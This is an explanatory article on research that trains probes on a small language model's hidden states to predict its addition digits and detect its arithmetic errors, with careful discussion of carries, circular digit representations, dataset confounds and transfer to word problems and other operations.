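# Detecting a language model's arithmetic errors from its hidden states

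## What are the probes, and which hidden states do they read?

When a small language model adds two three-digit numbers, a simple classifier trained on its internal activations can identify both the digit the model is about to write and the correct digit from the activations just before the answer begins. Similar classifiers can predict with over 90% accuracy whether the model's digit will be correct.

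Both results come from *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025). The three researchers, at ETH Zürich, presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, posted a preprint in July 2025 and published the final version that November at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. The workshop abstract described a test on "multi-step arithmetic reasoning"; the final abstract narrowed this to structured, addition-only word problems.

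### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Sun and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B IT, a small open model from Google DeepMind, whose tokens for numbers are single digits. ("2B" gives its rough size, two billion parameters, and "IT" means that it had extra training in following instructions.)

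The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that the 2B model has 26 layers and uses lists of 2,304 numbers. Each layer computes something from the lists for the current token and earlier ones, then adds the result to the current token's list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer, for one token, is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to choose the next token.

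A probe is a much smaller model trained to predict some quantity from a language model's hidden states, while the language model stays fixed. If the probe predicts well on hidden states it wasn't trained on, those states contain information about the quantity in a form the probe can extract, but the language model may not use that information.

Sun and colleagues took hidden states only at the "=" just before the answer. Their prompt gives two worked examples and tells the model to reply with only an equation, so the model copies out both numbers, then writes "=" and the sum. The model picks the first digit of its answer from the last-layer hidden state at "=", which makes that digit easy for a probe to predict from the same vector. This doesn't help a probe predict the *correct* digit when the model is about to write a wrong one.

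### Why the first digit is the hard one

People add from right to left because each column can pass a carry to the column on its left. A language model writes from left to right, and Gemma 2 writes one digit per token, so at "=" it has to produce the hundreds digit before it has written the tens or units digit, even though those columns determine whether a carry reaches the hundreds.

The problems 347 + 252 = 599 and 347 + 253 = 600 differ only by one in the last digit of the second number, but this changes the first digit of the answer from 5 to 6. In the first problem, the units and the tens each add up to 9, so nothing carries. In the second, the units add up to 10 and carry a 1 into the tens, which then also add up to 10 and carry a 1 into the hundreds.

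Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write out the rule for addition column by column. If *t* is the sum of the digits in a column and *c* is the carry from the right, the column's total is *T* = *t* + *c*. The digit written is the remainder when *T* is divided by 10, and the carry passed on is the number of whole tens in *T*. When adding two numbers, the digits in the tens column are usually enough to determine whether a carry reaches the hundreds. If they sum to 8 or less, it never does, and if they sum to 10 or more, it always does. The carry depends on the units column only when the tens digits sum to exactly 9, which happens about one time in ten for random digits. Baeumel and colleagues give the example 147 + 255 = 402, and argue that models get such sums wrong because the models look only one column ahead.

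The difficulty depends partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a single token for every number up to 999, so it writes a three-digit sum as one token and needs all three digits ready at "=". Gemma 2 needs only the hundreds digit at that point, which is the digit Sun and colleagues trained their probes to predict. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a limitation of the earlier work and instead read hidden states at every digit of the answer.

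### The sums

The hundreds digit is also the one Gemma 2 most often gets wrong. Sun and colleagues ran the model on 319,972 of the 320,400 possible sums of two three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000. It got 3,329 of them (1.04%) wrong. All but one of the wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit, about two thirds had a wrong tens digit, and about one in six had a wrong units digit. In a separate comparison of prompts, the error rate was slightly higher, at 1.4% with two worked examples in the prompt and 1.7% with none.

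With errors this rare, a detector that always predicted "right" would be about 99% accurate but would never catch an error. Sun and colleagues therefore built a smaller dataset. They grouped the sums by the hundreds digit that the model wrote, which runs from 2 to 9 because two three-digit numbers cannot add up to less than 200. From each group they drew 100 sums, including some where the model got the hundreds digit right and some where it got it wrong. They used 70% of the resulting 800 sums to train the probes and 30% to test them.

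The probes were trained on 560 sums, and each hidden state consists of 2,304 numbers. Even the simplest probe has more adjustable weights than training examples, so it could fit the training sums perfectly without learning a pattern that holds for other sums. Only accuracy on the 240 test sums is evidence that a probe has learned such a pattern.

### Four ways to read a digit

Sun and colleagues tried four kinds of digit probe. At each layer, they trained two probes of each kind, one to predict the digit the model writes and one to predict the correct digit. In the formulas below, **x** is the hidden state, and **w**·**x** is a sum of its 2,304 numbers weighted by the learned weights **w**.

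| Probe | What it computes | How that becomes a digit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | **w**·**x** + *b* | Round the result to the nearest digit |
| Logistic | **w**ₖ·**x** + *b*ₖ for each digit *k* from 0 to 9 | Take the digit with the highest score |
| Network (MLP) | **W**₂ᵀ ReLU(**W**₁ᵀ**x** + **b**₁) + **b**₂, with 512 units in the middle | Take the digit with the highest of ten scores |
| Circular | *θ* = atan2(**w**₁·**x**, **w**₂·**x**) | Multiply the angle by 10/2π and round |

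ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the network detect patterns that a single weighted sum cannot express. The function atan2 takes the two coordinates of a point and returns its angle around the origin.

The probes rely on different assumptions about how the hidden state represents digits. The linear probe works only if the digits lie in order and evenly spaced along one direction. The logistic probe does not require this and uses a separate direction for each digit. The circular probe uses two directions for all ten digits.

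Those two directions define a plane in the 2,304-dimensional space, and the probe projects the hidden state onto it. Suppose the projected point is at −0.81 across and 0.59 up. Its angle, measured anticlockwise from the right, is 2.51 radians. A full turn is 2π, or 6.28 radians, so each of the ten digits gets 0.628 radians. Dividing 2.51 by 0.628 gives 4.0, so the probe outputs 4. Distance from the centre doesn't affect the result, so a point twice as far out at the same angle would also give 4.

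The digits 9 and 0 are next to each other on a circle but at opposite ends of a line. The 800 sums don't test this difference, because none of their answers begins with 0 or 1.

### Where the circle comes from

The circular probe draws on work outside error detection. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models place the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and do the same with the months. By editing the hidden states of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They credit the idea to studies of tiny networks trained only on clock-style arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a limit.

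Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained a separate circular probe for each digit of a number. The target for a digit *t* was the point (cos 2π*t*/10, sin 2π*t*/10). They used separate probes because models' mistakes seem to change one digit and leave the rest intact. When the right answer is 833, a model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834, which would be odd if it stored the number as a single noisy quantity. On numbers not seen in training, the base 10 probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. Base 5 probes reached 67% and 72%, and every other base stayed below 20%. A single circular probe for the whole number recovered the number in under 1% of cases.

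Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses these circles. They gave Llama 3 8B a prompt of the form "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit of the first number to the opposite side of its circle, which should shift that digit by 5 and turn 375 into, say, 325. The model's answer changed to exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A comparable edit that treated the number as a point on a line succeeded less than 1% of the time. This is decent evidence that the model makes some use of the circles, but the method usually missed its exact target, so it has not captured everything. Levy and Geva allow that the model may also hold other representations of the same number.

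Their probes read numbers that were already in the prompt. Sun and colleagues used the same kind of probe at "=", where the number it reads has not yet been written, so its success there was not guaranteed.

Other work supports the general picture. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a process like turning the hands of a clock. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found wave-like patterns in how six models from three families represent numbers. A probe built from sine waves recovered numbers with over 90% accuracy from most layers and did worst at the first and last.

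Two later papers give reasons not to infer too much from the geometry. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that repeating patterns with a period of ten appear in the number representations of nearly every language model, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger pattern of this kind than a transformer trained on the same data, yet a probe for a number's last digit did no better than chance on the LSTM. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) re-examined the weekday circle and found seven separate states arranged in a ring, with nothing meaningful between them.

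Neither finding counts against using the circular probe, because it needs only ten distinguishable angles and the space between them can be empty. But Fu and colleagues' results mean that a visible circular pattern is not enough to show that the digit can be read. The evidence for that has to come from the probe's accuracy on new sums.

### Five error detectors

To get from reading digits to predicting errors, Sun and colleagues built five detectors.

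Three of the detectors are pairs of digit probes (logistic, network and circular). In each pair, one probe predicts the digit the model will write and the other predicts the correct digit. The researchers trained the two probes separately, and the detector predicts an error whenever they disagree. Training the second probe requires the correct digits, but neither probe needs examples labelled "right" or "wrong". The detector outputs only yes or no, and a mistake by either probe can cause a false alarm.

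The single network has one hidden layer of 512 units and two outputs, one for "right" and one for "wrong", and it learns only from those labels. With 2,304 inputs, it has about 1.2 million adjustable weights. Its training doesn't require it to compare two digits, so it can use any feature of the hidden state that correlates with errors, including signs that the sum is difficult.

The last detector is a circular pair of probes that Sun and colleagues trained jointly on right and wrong answers. The probes produce angles *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, and the printed formula for the output is σ(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An output near 1 should mean that the model's digit is right. Taken literally, this formula cannot test whether the two angles agree, because equal angles give σ(0) = 0.5, midway between "wrong" and "right". The output rises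 to 0.65 if the first angle is one digit ahead of the second and falls to 0.35 if it is one digit behind.

The printed formula may leave out a step, such as taking the size of the difference and comparing it with a threshold. Or the formula may be accurate, and the angles no longer represent digits. Joint training optimizes the pair only to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it could produce any two angles whose difference tends to be positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. The joint pair would then resemble the single network more than the three pairs that compare digits.

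## How well do the probes spot wrong sums, and what are they picking up?

On the held-out test sums, the best error detectors were right about 95% of the time. About half the answers in the set are wrong, so a detector that always gave the same output would score about 50%. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of worked examples in the prompt, the best detector scored 94.6% with none, 95.8% with one and 95.4% with two. Those differences are too small to distinguish from chance. With 240 test sums, chance can move a score of 95% by about 3 points in either direction, and the gap between 94.6% and 95.8% is three sums. The scores are probably also slightly high, because each comes from the best of five detectors tried at 26 layers.

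### Accuracy by layer

In the first layers, the error detectors do no better than guessing, and a plot of the hidden states at layer 15 shows no grouping by digit. By layer 25, the states form clusters by hundreds digit, arranged roughly in a circle. The circular, logistic and network probes get better with depth at predicting the digit Gemma 2 is about to write, and their accuracy levels off at about 92% in the last four or five layers. Their accuracy in predicting the correct digit passes 90%, and most of the error detectors also pass 90% in detecting errors.

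Wen and colleagues found a more abrupt change in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers, when it added three ten-digit numbers. Probes could detect almost nothing about the digits until layer 24, where their accuracy jumped.

The probes could score higher than 92%. The last-layer hidden state fully determines the digit, so the other 8% must be due to the probes, which had only 560 sums to learn from. Wen and colleagues had more data, and their logistic probe read Qwen3-4B's next digit with 98.81% accuracy. A probe's accuracy is therefore a lower limit on how much information the hidden state contains.

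Two imperfect digit probes make a good error detector probably because their mistakes are related. If one probe is right 92% of the time and the other 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on only 83% of sums. But when Gemma 2's answer is right, both probes should give the same digit, and if they misread it in the same way, they still agree.

### Why ten scores work where one number fails

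The linear probe did badly at every layer, although the logistic probe also uses only weighted sums, ten of them instead of one.

A single weighted sum measures the hidden state's position along one line. Suppose the ten digits sit evenly around a circle of radius 1, 36 degrees apart, with 0 at the right. Then 4 is at 144 degrees and 6 is at 216 degrees, and both have a horizontal position of −0.81. A probe that measures horizontal position cannot tell them apart. Tilting the line separates 4 from 6 but pushes other digits together, and no tilt puts all ten in order at equal distances, which is what rounding to the nearest digit requires.

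The logistic probe avoids this problem. For a state at 144 degrees, the direction for 4 gives a score of 1, the directions for 3 and 5 give 0.81, and the rest give less, so choosing the highest score gives the correct digit, 4.

The circular probe's success would fit an arc with a gap as well as a full circle, because no answers began with 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues take it as support for a circular code. In Qwen3-4B, however, Wen and colleagues found the digits in sequence with 0 and 9 far apart, which is closer to a bent line than to a circle.

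### Does the hidden state contain the correct digit?

A probe that copied Gemma 2's digit would be right on about half of this dataset. The correct-digit probes score above 90%, so they must be doing more than copying. Even a correct-digit probe that was right on every sum Gemma 2 got right would need to be right on about 80% of the sums Gemma 2 got wrong to reach 90% overall.

One possible explanation is that a probe may simply have learned to add the two numbers in the problem, since the hidden state also carries information about them. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained network probes at layer 5 to read the numbers' six digits, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. They reasoned that if the correct-digit probe were doing the addition itself, it should succeed wherever it can read the inputs, including at layer 5, but it succeeds only in the late layers.

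They say the evidence does not fully justify claiming that the probes recover a clean representation of the correct answer. They think it more plausible that the hidden state holds partial, noisy information about the result, which the probes learn to refine and the model may not fully use.

The probe could still be doing some of the arithmetic itself. Learning to add from separate digits would be hard with 560 examples, so the failure at layer 5 shows only that the probe can't do the whole sum. By the late layers, Gemma 2 may have added the hundreds column and formed some estimate of the carry without combining them properly. The probe would then just have to combine them, which is much easier than adding from separate digits. In Qwen3-4B, at least, Wen and colleagues could read the last digit of the column's own total with 98.60% accuracy and the incoming carry with 96.84%.

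### Where the wrong carries come from

Baeumel and colleagues suppose that a model chooses the carry into the hundreds column at random when the tens digits alone don't determine it, which happens when they add up to 9. They tested Gemma 2 2B on five groups of 100 sums. The model got the hundreds digit right 96 to 99% of the time when the tens digits determined the carry. When the tens digits added up to 9, it was right 75% of the time if there was no carry from the units and 68% if there was one.

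They also changed the carry directly in the larger Gemma 2 9B. They took the activity of neurons associated with the tens digit in sums such as 347 + 482, where the tens column produces a carry, and inserted it into 347 + 231, which has no carry. The probability of the correct hundreds digit, 5, fell by about 50 percentage points, and that of 6 rose by about 49. This is good evidence that the tens column affects the hundreds digit through those neurons.

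Random guessing between two digits explains the results less well. It would make the model right on half of the difficult sums, but the model was right on 68 to 75% of them. If Gemma 2 guessed on the one sum in ten where the tens digits add up to 9, it would get about 5% of all hundreds digits wrong. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it got at most 1.7% of answers wrong. So the units column seems to have some influence on the model's answer.

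Wen and colleagues suppose that the model forms a continuous estimate of the carry and rounds it down to a whole number. In a three-digit sum, the exact value for the carry into the hundreds column is the total of the tens digits divided by 10, plus the total of the units digits divided by 100. For 347 + 252 that is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, which rounds down to the correct carry, 0. But the model's estimate contains random noise, and a little noise can push it past 1, making the carry 1 instead.

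Their formula for the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(*δ*/*σ*) + Q((1 − *δ*)/*σ*).

*δ* is the part of the exact estimate after the decimal point, *σ* is the typical size of the noise, and Q(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal random variable exceeds *z*. The first term covers noise that pulls the estimate below its whole-number part, so the model misses a carry. The second covers noise that pushes the estimate up to the next whole number, so the model adds an unneeded carry.

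For Qwen3-4B, *σ* was about 0.05. For 347 + 252, this makes the second term Q(0.01/0.05) = Q(0.2), or 42%, and the first term practically zero. The table compares a few sums under both accounts.

| Sum | Exact carry estimate | Chance of a wrong carry, noise 0.05 | One-column lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 315 + 432 = 747 | 0.47 | almost 0 | settled |
| 341 + 250 = 591 | 0.91 | 4% | coin toss |
| 347 + 252 = 599 | 0.99 | 42% | coin toss |
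| 347 + 253 = 600 | 1.00 | 50% | coin toss |
| 351 + 250 = 601 | 1.01 | 42% | settled |

The percentages are only illustrative, because the noise level comes from another model and a different task. The noise grew with the number of addends, from 0.05 for three to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five, so it may well be smaller for two. The formula also describes the middle digits of an answer best, and Wen and colleagues report that the first digit, which Sun and colleagues probe, departs from the pattern.

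Still, the formula predicts Gemma 2's error rates surprisingly well. With a noise level of 0.05, its average error rate over random digits is 24% when the tens digits add up to 9 and the units don't carry, and 32% when they do. Baeumel and colleagues measured 25% and 32%. With 100 sums in each group, a match that close is partly luck. The version of Gemma 2 in the probing study makes fewer mistakes, so it would need a lower noise level, around 0.015.

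At the position Wen and colleagues studied, about 93% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits were off by exactly one, which is what a missed or extra carry would produce. The researchers also pushed hidden states along the line from one digit's cluster towards the next. In the examples they show, states well inside a cluster needed a larger push to switch digits than states near a boundary.

Wen and colleagues trained logistic probes for several quantities on the same hidden states. The probes predicted the digit the model would write with 98.81% accuracy and the correct digit with 94.85%, but whether the two matched with only 82.41%. The researchers think the correctness probe detects how ambiguous a state is, meaning how close it lies to the boundary between two digits, rather than a distinct error signal.

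That 82% is well below the 95% on Gemma 2, but the two are hard to compare. A single logistic probe is poorly suited to the task because an answer can be close to any of several boundaries, whereas a network can learn each one. The mix of sums also matters, because if a detector relies on closeness to a boundary, it will do best when few of the right answers lie near one.

### Wrong answers or just hard sums?

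Sun and colleagues did not match the right and wrong answers for carries when they chose the 800 sums in their Gemma 2 dataset. If mistakes cluster where the carry is hard to determine, the wrong half of the data probably consists mostly of hard sums and the right half mostly of easy ones. A detector could then score well by recognizing hard sums, whether or not the hidden state shows that a particular answer is wrong.

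The crude rule of calling an answer wrong whenever the tens digits add up to 9 gives a sense of how much this could matter. With the error rates that Baeumel and colleagues report, the rule would catch about three in five mistakes and wrongly flag 7 or 8% of right answers, for a score of about 77% on a set where half the answers are wrong. If all of the model's mistakes fell on such sums, the rule would score about 95%, the same as the best detectors, without using the hidden states. The true figure for Sun and colleagues' data presumably lies in between, and they could compute it from the sums they already have.

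The correct-digit probe faces the same problem. When Gemma 2 writes 6 as the first digit of 347 + 252, the correct digit, 5, was probably a close second. So a probe could output a digit when the state lies well inside that digit's cluster, and when the state lies between two clusters, output the digit that the model is *not* about to write. This rule would do well on a dataset of easy right answers and borderline wrong ones, although it uses no information about which digit is correct. It would fail on borderline sums that the model gets right. Nothing in the published results shows that the probes work this way, but the operand test doesn't rule it out.

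Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a general form of the objection. The usual score for a detector is its AUROC: the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of these right-wrong pairs come from two attempts at the same problem and the rest from different problems, so the score splits in two:

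AUROC = *λ* × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − *λ*) × (AUROC between problems),

where *λ* is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. A detector that knows only how hard each problem is scores exactly 0.5 within problems, but it can score very highly between them. If the data contain one attempt per problem, *λ* is 0, and the overall score cannot show whether the detector knows anything about the attempt itself.

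A probe can score much better across problems than within a single problem. Bulut rebuilt a probe that predicts from the first four tokens of a written solution whether the final answer will be right. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems, but only 0.496 within problems, measured on the 22 that had enough right and wrong attempts to compare.

Bulut studied long solutions to competition-style problems, so applying this to addition is an inference. But the addition data have the same design, with one answer per sum. Sampling more answers to each sum wouldn't help, because repeating the same prompt gives the same hidden states at "=". A fair comparison would have to vary the prompt or match right and wrong sums for difficulty.

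Bulut's negative result challenges these findings less than his argument does, because he probed only four tokens into a long solution, when nearly all the work was still to come. At "=", Gemma 2 has already done all the computation that goes into the first digit of its answer, so there is much more for a probe to detect.

### What survives the objection

A detector of hard sums is still useful to someone who only wants to know which answers to check. Bulut makes the same point about choosing which problems need more effort. But the model answers most hard sums correctly. At Gemma 2's natural error rate of about 1.4%, a detector that is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would raise about four false alarms for every real error.

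Some evidence also suggests that hidden states contain information beyond how hard a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The paper compared right and wrong answers to the same logic question, using only hidden states from before the model had stated an answer. A probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%). Using token probabilities and simple facts about the question instead gave 52%.

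That signal is real but narrow. It was strongest where the wrong answer would come sooner than the right one, so the probe may have detected that the model was about to finish early. A simple classifier that used only the text did equally well. On grade-school math problems the probe scored 53%, which Kirin counts as unresolved.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on harder mathematics problems, with five attempts at each. In four models, their probes gave wrong attempts higher error scores on average than right attempts at the same problem. The average gap ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the probes would give the wrong attempt the higher score in about 54% to 69% of pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. In a fifth model, trained for reasoning, right attempts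 had the higher average score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A probe on hidden states should also outperform simpler methods that don't need them. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) found that a probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 when predicting whether a long solution would end in the right answer. A classifier that used eleven features of the written text, such as the number and length of its sentences, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

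For addition, an obvious baseline that needs little extra compute is the model's own output probabilities. At "=", Gemma 2 assigns a probability to every possible next digit, and similar probabilities for 5 and 6 already signal a possible error. If mistakes happen near the boundary between two digits, this signal should appear in just those cases. Sun and colleagues report no comparison with this baseline in their July 2025 preprint. Yuan and colleagues did compare a probe with the model's probabilities, and the probe scored much higher, 0.953 against 0.676. But they used the probability of an entire written solution, where most tokens have nothing to do with the mistake. In a three-digit sum the mistake is almost always in the first digit, so the probability of that one token should be a much stronger baseline.

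## Do the probes still work in word problems, other operations and other models?

Language models usually do arithmetic as part of another task, where a detector that works only on isolated sums would be of little use. Sun and colleagues therefore tested their probes on GSM8K, a 2021 set of grade-school math word problems.

### Sums inside word problems

The researchers kept only the problems that can be solved with addition alone. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each problem into a template with placeholders for the numbers, then filled the placeholders with random numbers from 100 to 999. Gemma 2 2B IT had to write out its working, or chain of thought, as a series of equations of the form *a* + *b* = *c*. The probes again took the hidden state at "=" as input.

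In one of these problems, Sarah buys 771, 611 and 505 pounds of different flours and already has 758 pounds at home. She has 2645 pounds in total, but Gemma 2 answered 2745. It wrote 771 + 611 + 505 = 1987, where the correct sum is 1887, and then correctly added 758 to the wrong total.

Gemma 2 got only 29.6% of the problems right. It followed the required format in 83% of its steps, and 94.1% of those steps were correct, but one bad step is enough to make an answer wrong.

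Sun and colleagues took one step from each response, either the first wrong equation or, if every equation was right, the first equation. This gave them 685 steps, about half of them wrong. They trained on 80% of the steps and tested on the other 137, so chance can move a test score of 85% by about 6 points either way.

The researchers do not say how they treated sums above 999. Two random numbers from 100 to 999 have a sum that large about 60% of the time. The first digit of the answer is then the thousands digit, not the hundreds digit that the probes are meant to predict. In the flour problem, the first digit is correct and the mistake is in the hundreds digit. The researchers describe the 685 steps as roughly balanced by hundreds digit, so they may have left out the larger sums. Or they may have trained the probes on the hundreds digit even when a thousands digit comes before it, in which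 case the probes had to predict a digit that Gemma 2 would generate one token later.

The way the researchers picked the steps may also have created a shortcut. Correct examples always come from the first equation in a response, which normally adds two of the problem's own three-digit numbers. Wrong examples can come from later equations, where one of the numbers is a running total and may have four digits. Unless the researchers removed the larger sums, a probe trained on these steps could score well partly by labeling any step that contains a four-digit number as wrong.

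The best probes trained on these steps predicted the digit Gemma 2 was about to write with about 92% accuracy, the same as for isolated sums, although the circular probe reached only about 85%. Predictions of the correct digit were less accurate than for isolated sums, at 80 to 90% in the best layers. Error detection was also less accurate, at 80 to 90%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the story around each sum adds noise to the hidden states.

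### Reusing detectors trained on isolated sums

Detectors trained only on isolated sums did almost as well on the word problems, with about 85% accuracy. Sun and colleagues conclude that Gemma 2 represents numbers in much the same way in both settings. This result is better evidence than the retrained probes' scores, because every sum in the detectors' training data was below 1,000, so they could not have learned the four-digit shortcut.

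The two settings are still similar, because in both Gemma 2 writes an equation with the numbers directly before "=", and only the text before the equation differs. A detector that merely recognizes hard sums should also transfer, since a sum with a borderline carry is probably just as hard in a word problem.

### Free-form reasoning

Sun and colleagues also tried dropping the fixed format. They asked Gemma 2 to think step by step and list the steps, which could mix words and numbers freely. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to pick out the numbers and the result in each step, then read Gemma 2's hidden state at the token just before the result, whatever that token was. The probes had been trained on isolated sums of numbers with three to five digits.

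| Test data | Training data | Model's digit | Correct digit | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated sums | Isolated sums | 92% | over 90% | about 95% |
| Word problems, fixed format | Word problems, fixed format | 92% | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| Word problems, fixed format | Isolated sums | not reported | not reported | about 85% |
| Word problems, free form | Isolated sums | 87% | 69% | 72% |

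The best free-form detector was the single network, at 72%, where guessing would score 50%. The pair of circular probes managed only 61%.

The correct digit became much harder to predict than the model's own digit. This makes sense because the last-layer hidden state has to determine only the model's own digit, however the step is worded. Half the answers were wrong, so with 69% accuracy the probe must have found the correct digit in at least 38% of the wrong steps, compared with at least 80% for isolated sums.

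These free-form scores are also slightly too high, because each comes from whichever of the 26 layers did best on the test steps. Each layer's score is partly luck, and the top score probably includes some good luck that wouldn't repeat on new steps. A fair test would choose the layer using one set of steps and measure accuracy on another. The published percentages are all consistent with a test set of 881 steps. With that many, choosing the best layer probably adds only a point or two, much less than the drop from 85% to 72%.

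A detector running while the model writes would also need a way to tell when a result is about to begin. In this experiment, GPT-4.1-mini found the results in the finished text.

Štefánik and colleagues found a similar gap for probes that read numbers already in a text. They trained some probes on synthetic arithmetic prompts and others on natural text, including recipes, legal dates, medical codes and word problems. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes trained on synthetic prompts did well on other synthetic prompts but poorly on natural text, while those trained on natural text did well on both.

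This fits the results from Gemma 2. The detectors transferred well when the equation kept its form and much less well when the wording could vary. Training on free-form steps might recover some of the lost accuracy, but Sun and colleagues don't report training a detector that way.

### Subtraction, longer numbers and a second model

Sun and colleagues trained new probes on a mixture of 800 subtractions and 800 additions. Their accuracy was comparable to that for addition alone. So one probe can handle both operations, but the experiment didn't test whether a probe trained only on addition would work on subtraction.

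They also trained probes on 900 sums of numbers from 100 to 99,999, balanced by first digit, and report similarly strong results. A carry that reaches the first digit can start several columns to its right, but such long chains of carries are rare in random sums, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well the probes do on the hardest cases.

The last of these experiments repeated the work on Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model whose architecture and training data differ from Gemma 2's. On isolated sums, the digit probes (except the linear one) and the error detectors again passed 90% accuracy in the later layers, and results on fixed-format word problems were similar. The researchers trained new probes for Phi-3, so only the method carried over. Both models are small and date from 2024, and larger models might make different mistakes.

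### Multiplication and division

Sun and colleagues did not test multiplication or division. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct result of all four basic operations from the hidden states of several models. For Llama 3.2 3B, they counted how often the probe for at least one layer gave the correct result when the model's answer was wrong.

| Operation | Model's accuracy | Model wrong, probe finds the correct result | Model right, probe misses the result |
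|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | no errors | 1.4% |
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% | 0.03% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% | 5.9% |

Multiplication is the most informative case, because the model is usually right but still makes a fair number of mistakes. The probes found the correct product in at least one layer in about 74% of the cases where the model was right and 26% of those where it was wrong. The subtraction figure describes only the 0.2% of cases that the model got wrong.

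On division, the probes are nearly always right even though the model is nearly always wrong, and it is hard to tell why. The model may work out the quotient and then fail to write it. But the probes were trained on correct quotients, so they may be doing part of the division themselves or relying on some quotients being more common than others.

Counting a problem as a success if a probe succeeds at any layer also inflates all three figures. That layer can differ between problems, and no one can tell which layer to trust without already knowing the answer, so the percentages don't measure how accurate a usable detector would be.

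Some evidence suggests that models use the patterns these probes read. When an answer was wrong, Štefánik and colleagues pushed the hidden state towards the pattern that the probe associates with the correct result. Across three models, this fixed at most about 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. It isn't a practical repair, because choosing the direction of the push requires knowing the correct result.

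Multiplication errors also differ in kind from addition errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four. They wanted to see whether Wen and colleagues' explanation of addition errors, that noise pushes the model's estimate of a carry past a whole number, also applies to multiplication.

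For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the best fit of that formula predicted the error rates worse than a flat line would (*R*² = −1.74). The researchers think this is probably because a model has to compute several partial products and then add them, which mixes errors from different stages. The carries are also much larger. In 99 × 99, the estimate for a single carry reaches 17, while in a sum of three numbers it can't exceed 3.

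When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even in 92.7% of 3,542 errors. Only four of the nine possible wrong digits match the correct one like this, so random guessing would give 44%. Two other Qwen models showed a weaker pattern, at 68% and 70%, and Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B showed none. Errors in the highest columns of the longest products looked more like those in addition, with 64% of the wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column off by one.

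Bolton and colleagues looked only at the models' answers and propose probing the hidden states next. If a hidden state in Qwen3.5-2B reliably encodes whether a digit is odd or even but not which digit it is, a probe for the correct digit will have less information to use than it does in addition. A detector that relies on closeness to a carry boundary would probably also do worse, at least in the lower columns.

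### Long chains of reasoning

Subhnil and colleagues studied a much broader task, finding where a long solution to a hard mathematics problem goes wrong. They used the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 on 35,854 problems. On both models, their probe for whether a solution would end in the right answer had an AUROC only about 0.04 higher than a classifier that used just the text. The researchers had decided in advance to count only a lead of at least 0.05 as evidence that the probe used information in the hidden states, so neither result qualified.

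To locate failures, they first needed a definition of the failing step. They cut each wrong solution off at various points, had the model continue from there, usually 8 or 16 times, and recorded the share of continuations that reached the correct answer. If *V*ₜ is the chance of success after step *t*, the failing step is

*t*\* = min{*t* : *V*ₛ ≤ 0.1 for every *s* ≥ *t*}.

The failing step is the first step after which the chance of success never rises above 10% again. Only some wrong solutions have a failing step in the middle, because some problems are too hard for the model from the start and some wrong solutions remain recoverable to the end. The correctness probe did badly on solutions that failed in the middle. For the 8B model, it rated 81% of them as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that remained recoverable.

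The failing step typically comes 70 to 75% of the way through a solution, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the solution's length. On the 4B model, the rule's guess was within two steps of the failing step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained to locate that step averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. On the 8B model, the researchers tested only one kind of probe, which scored 43% at best, compared with 50% for the rule.

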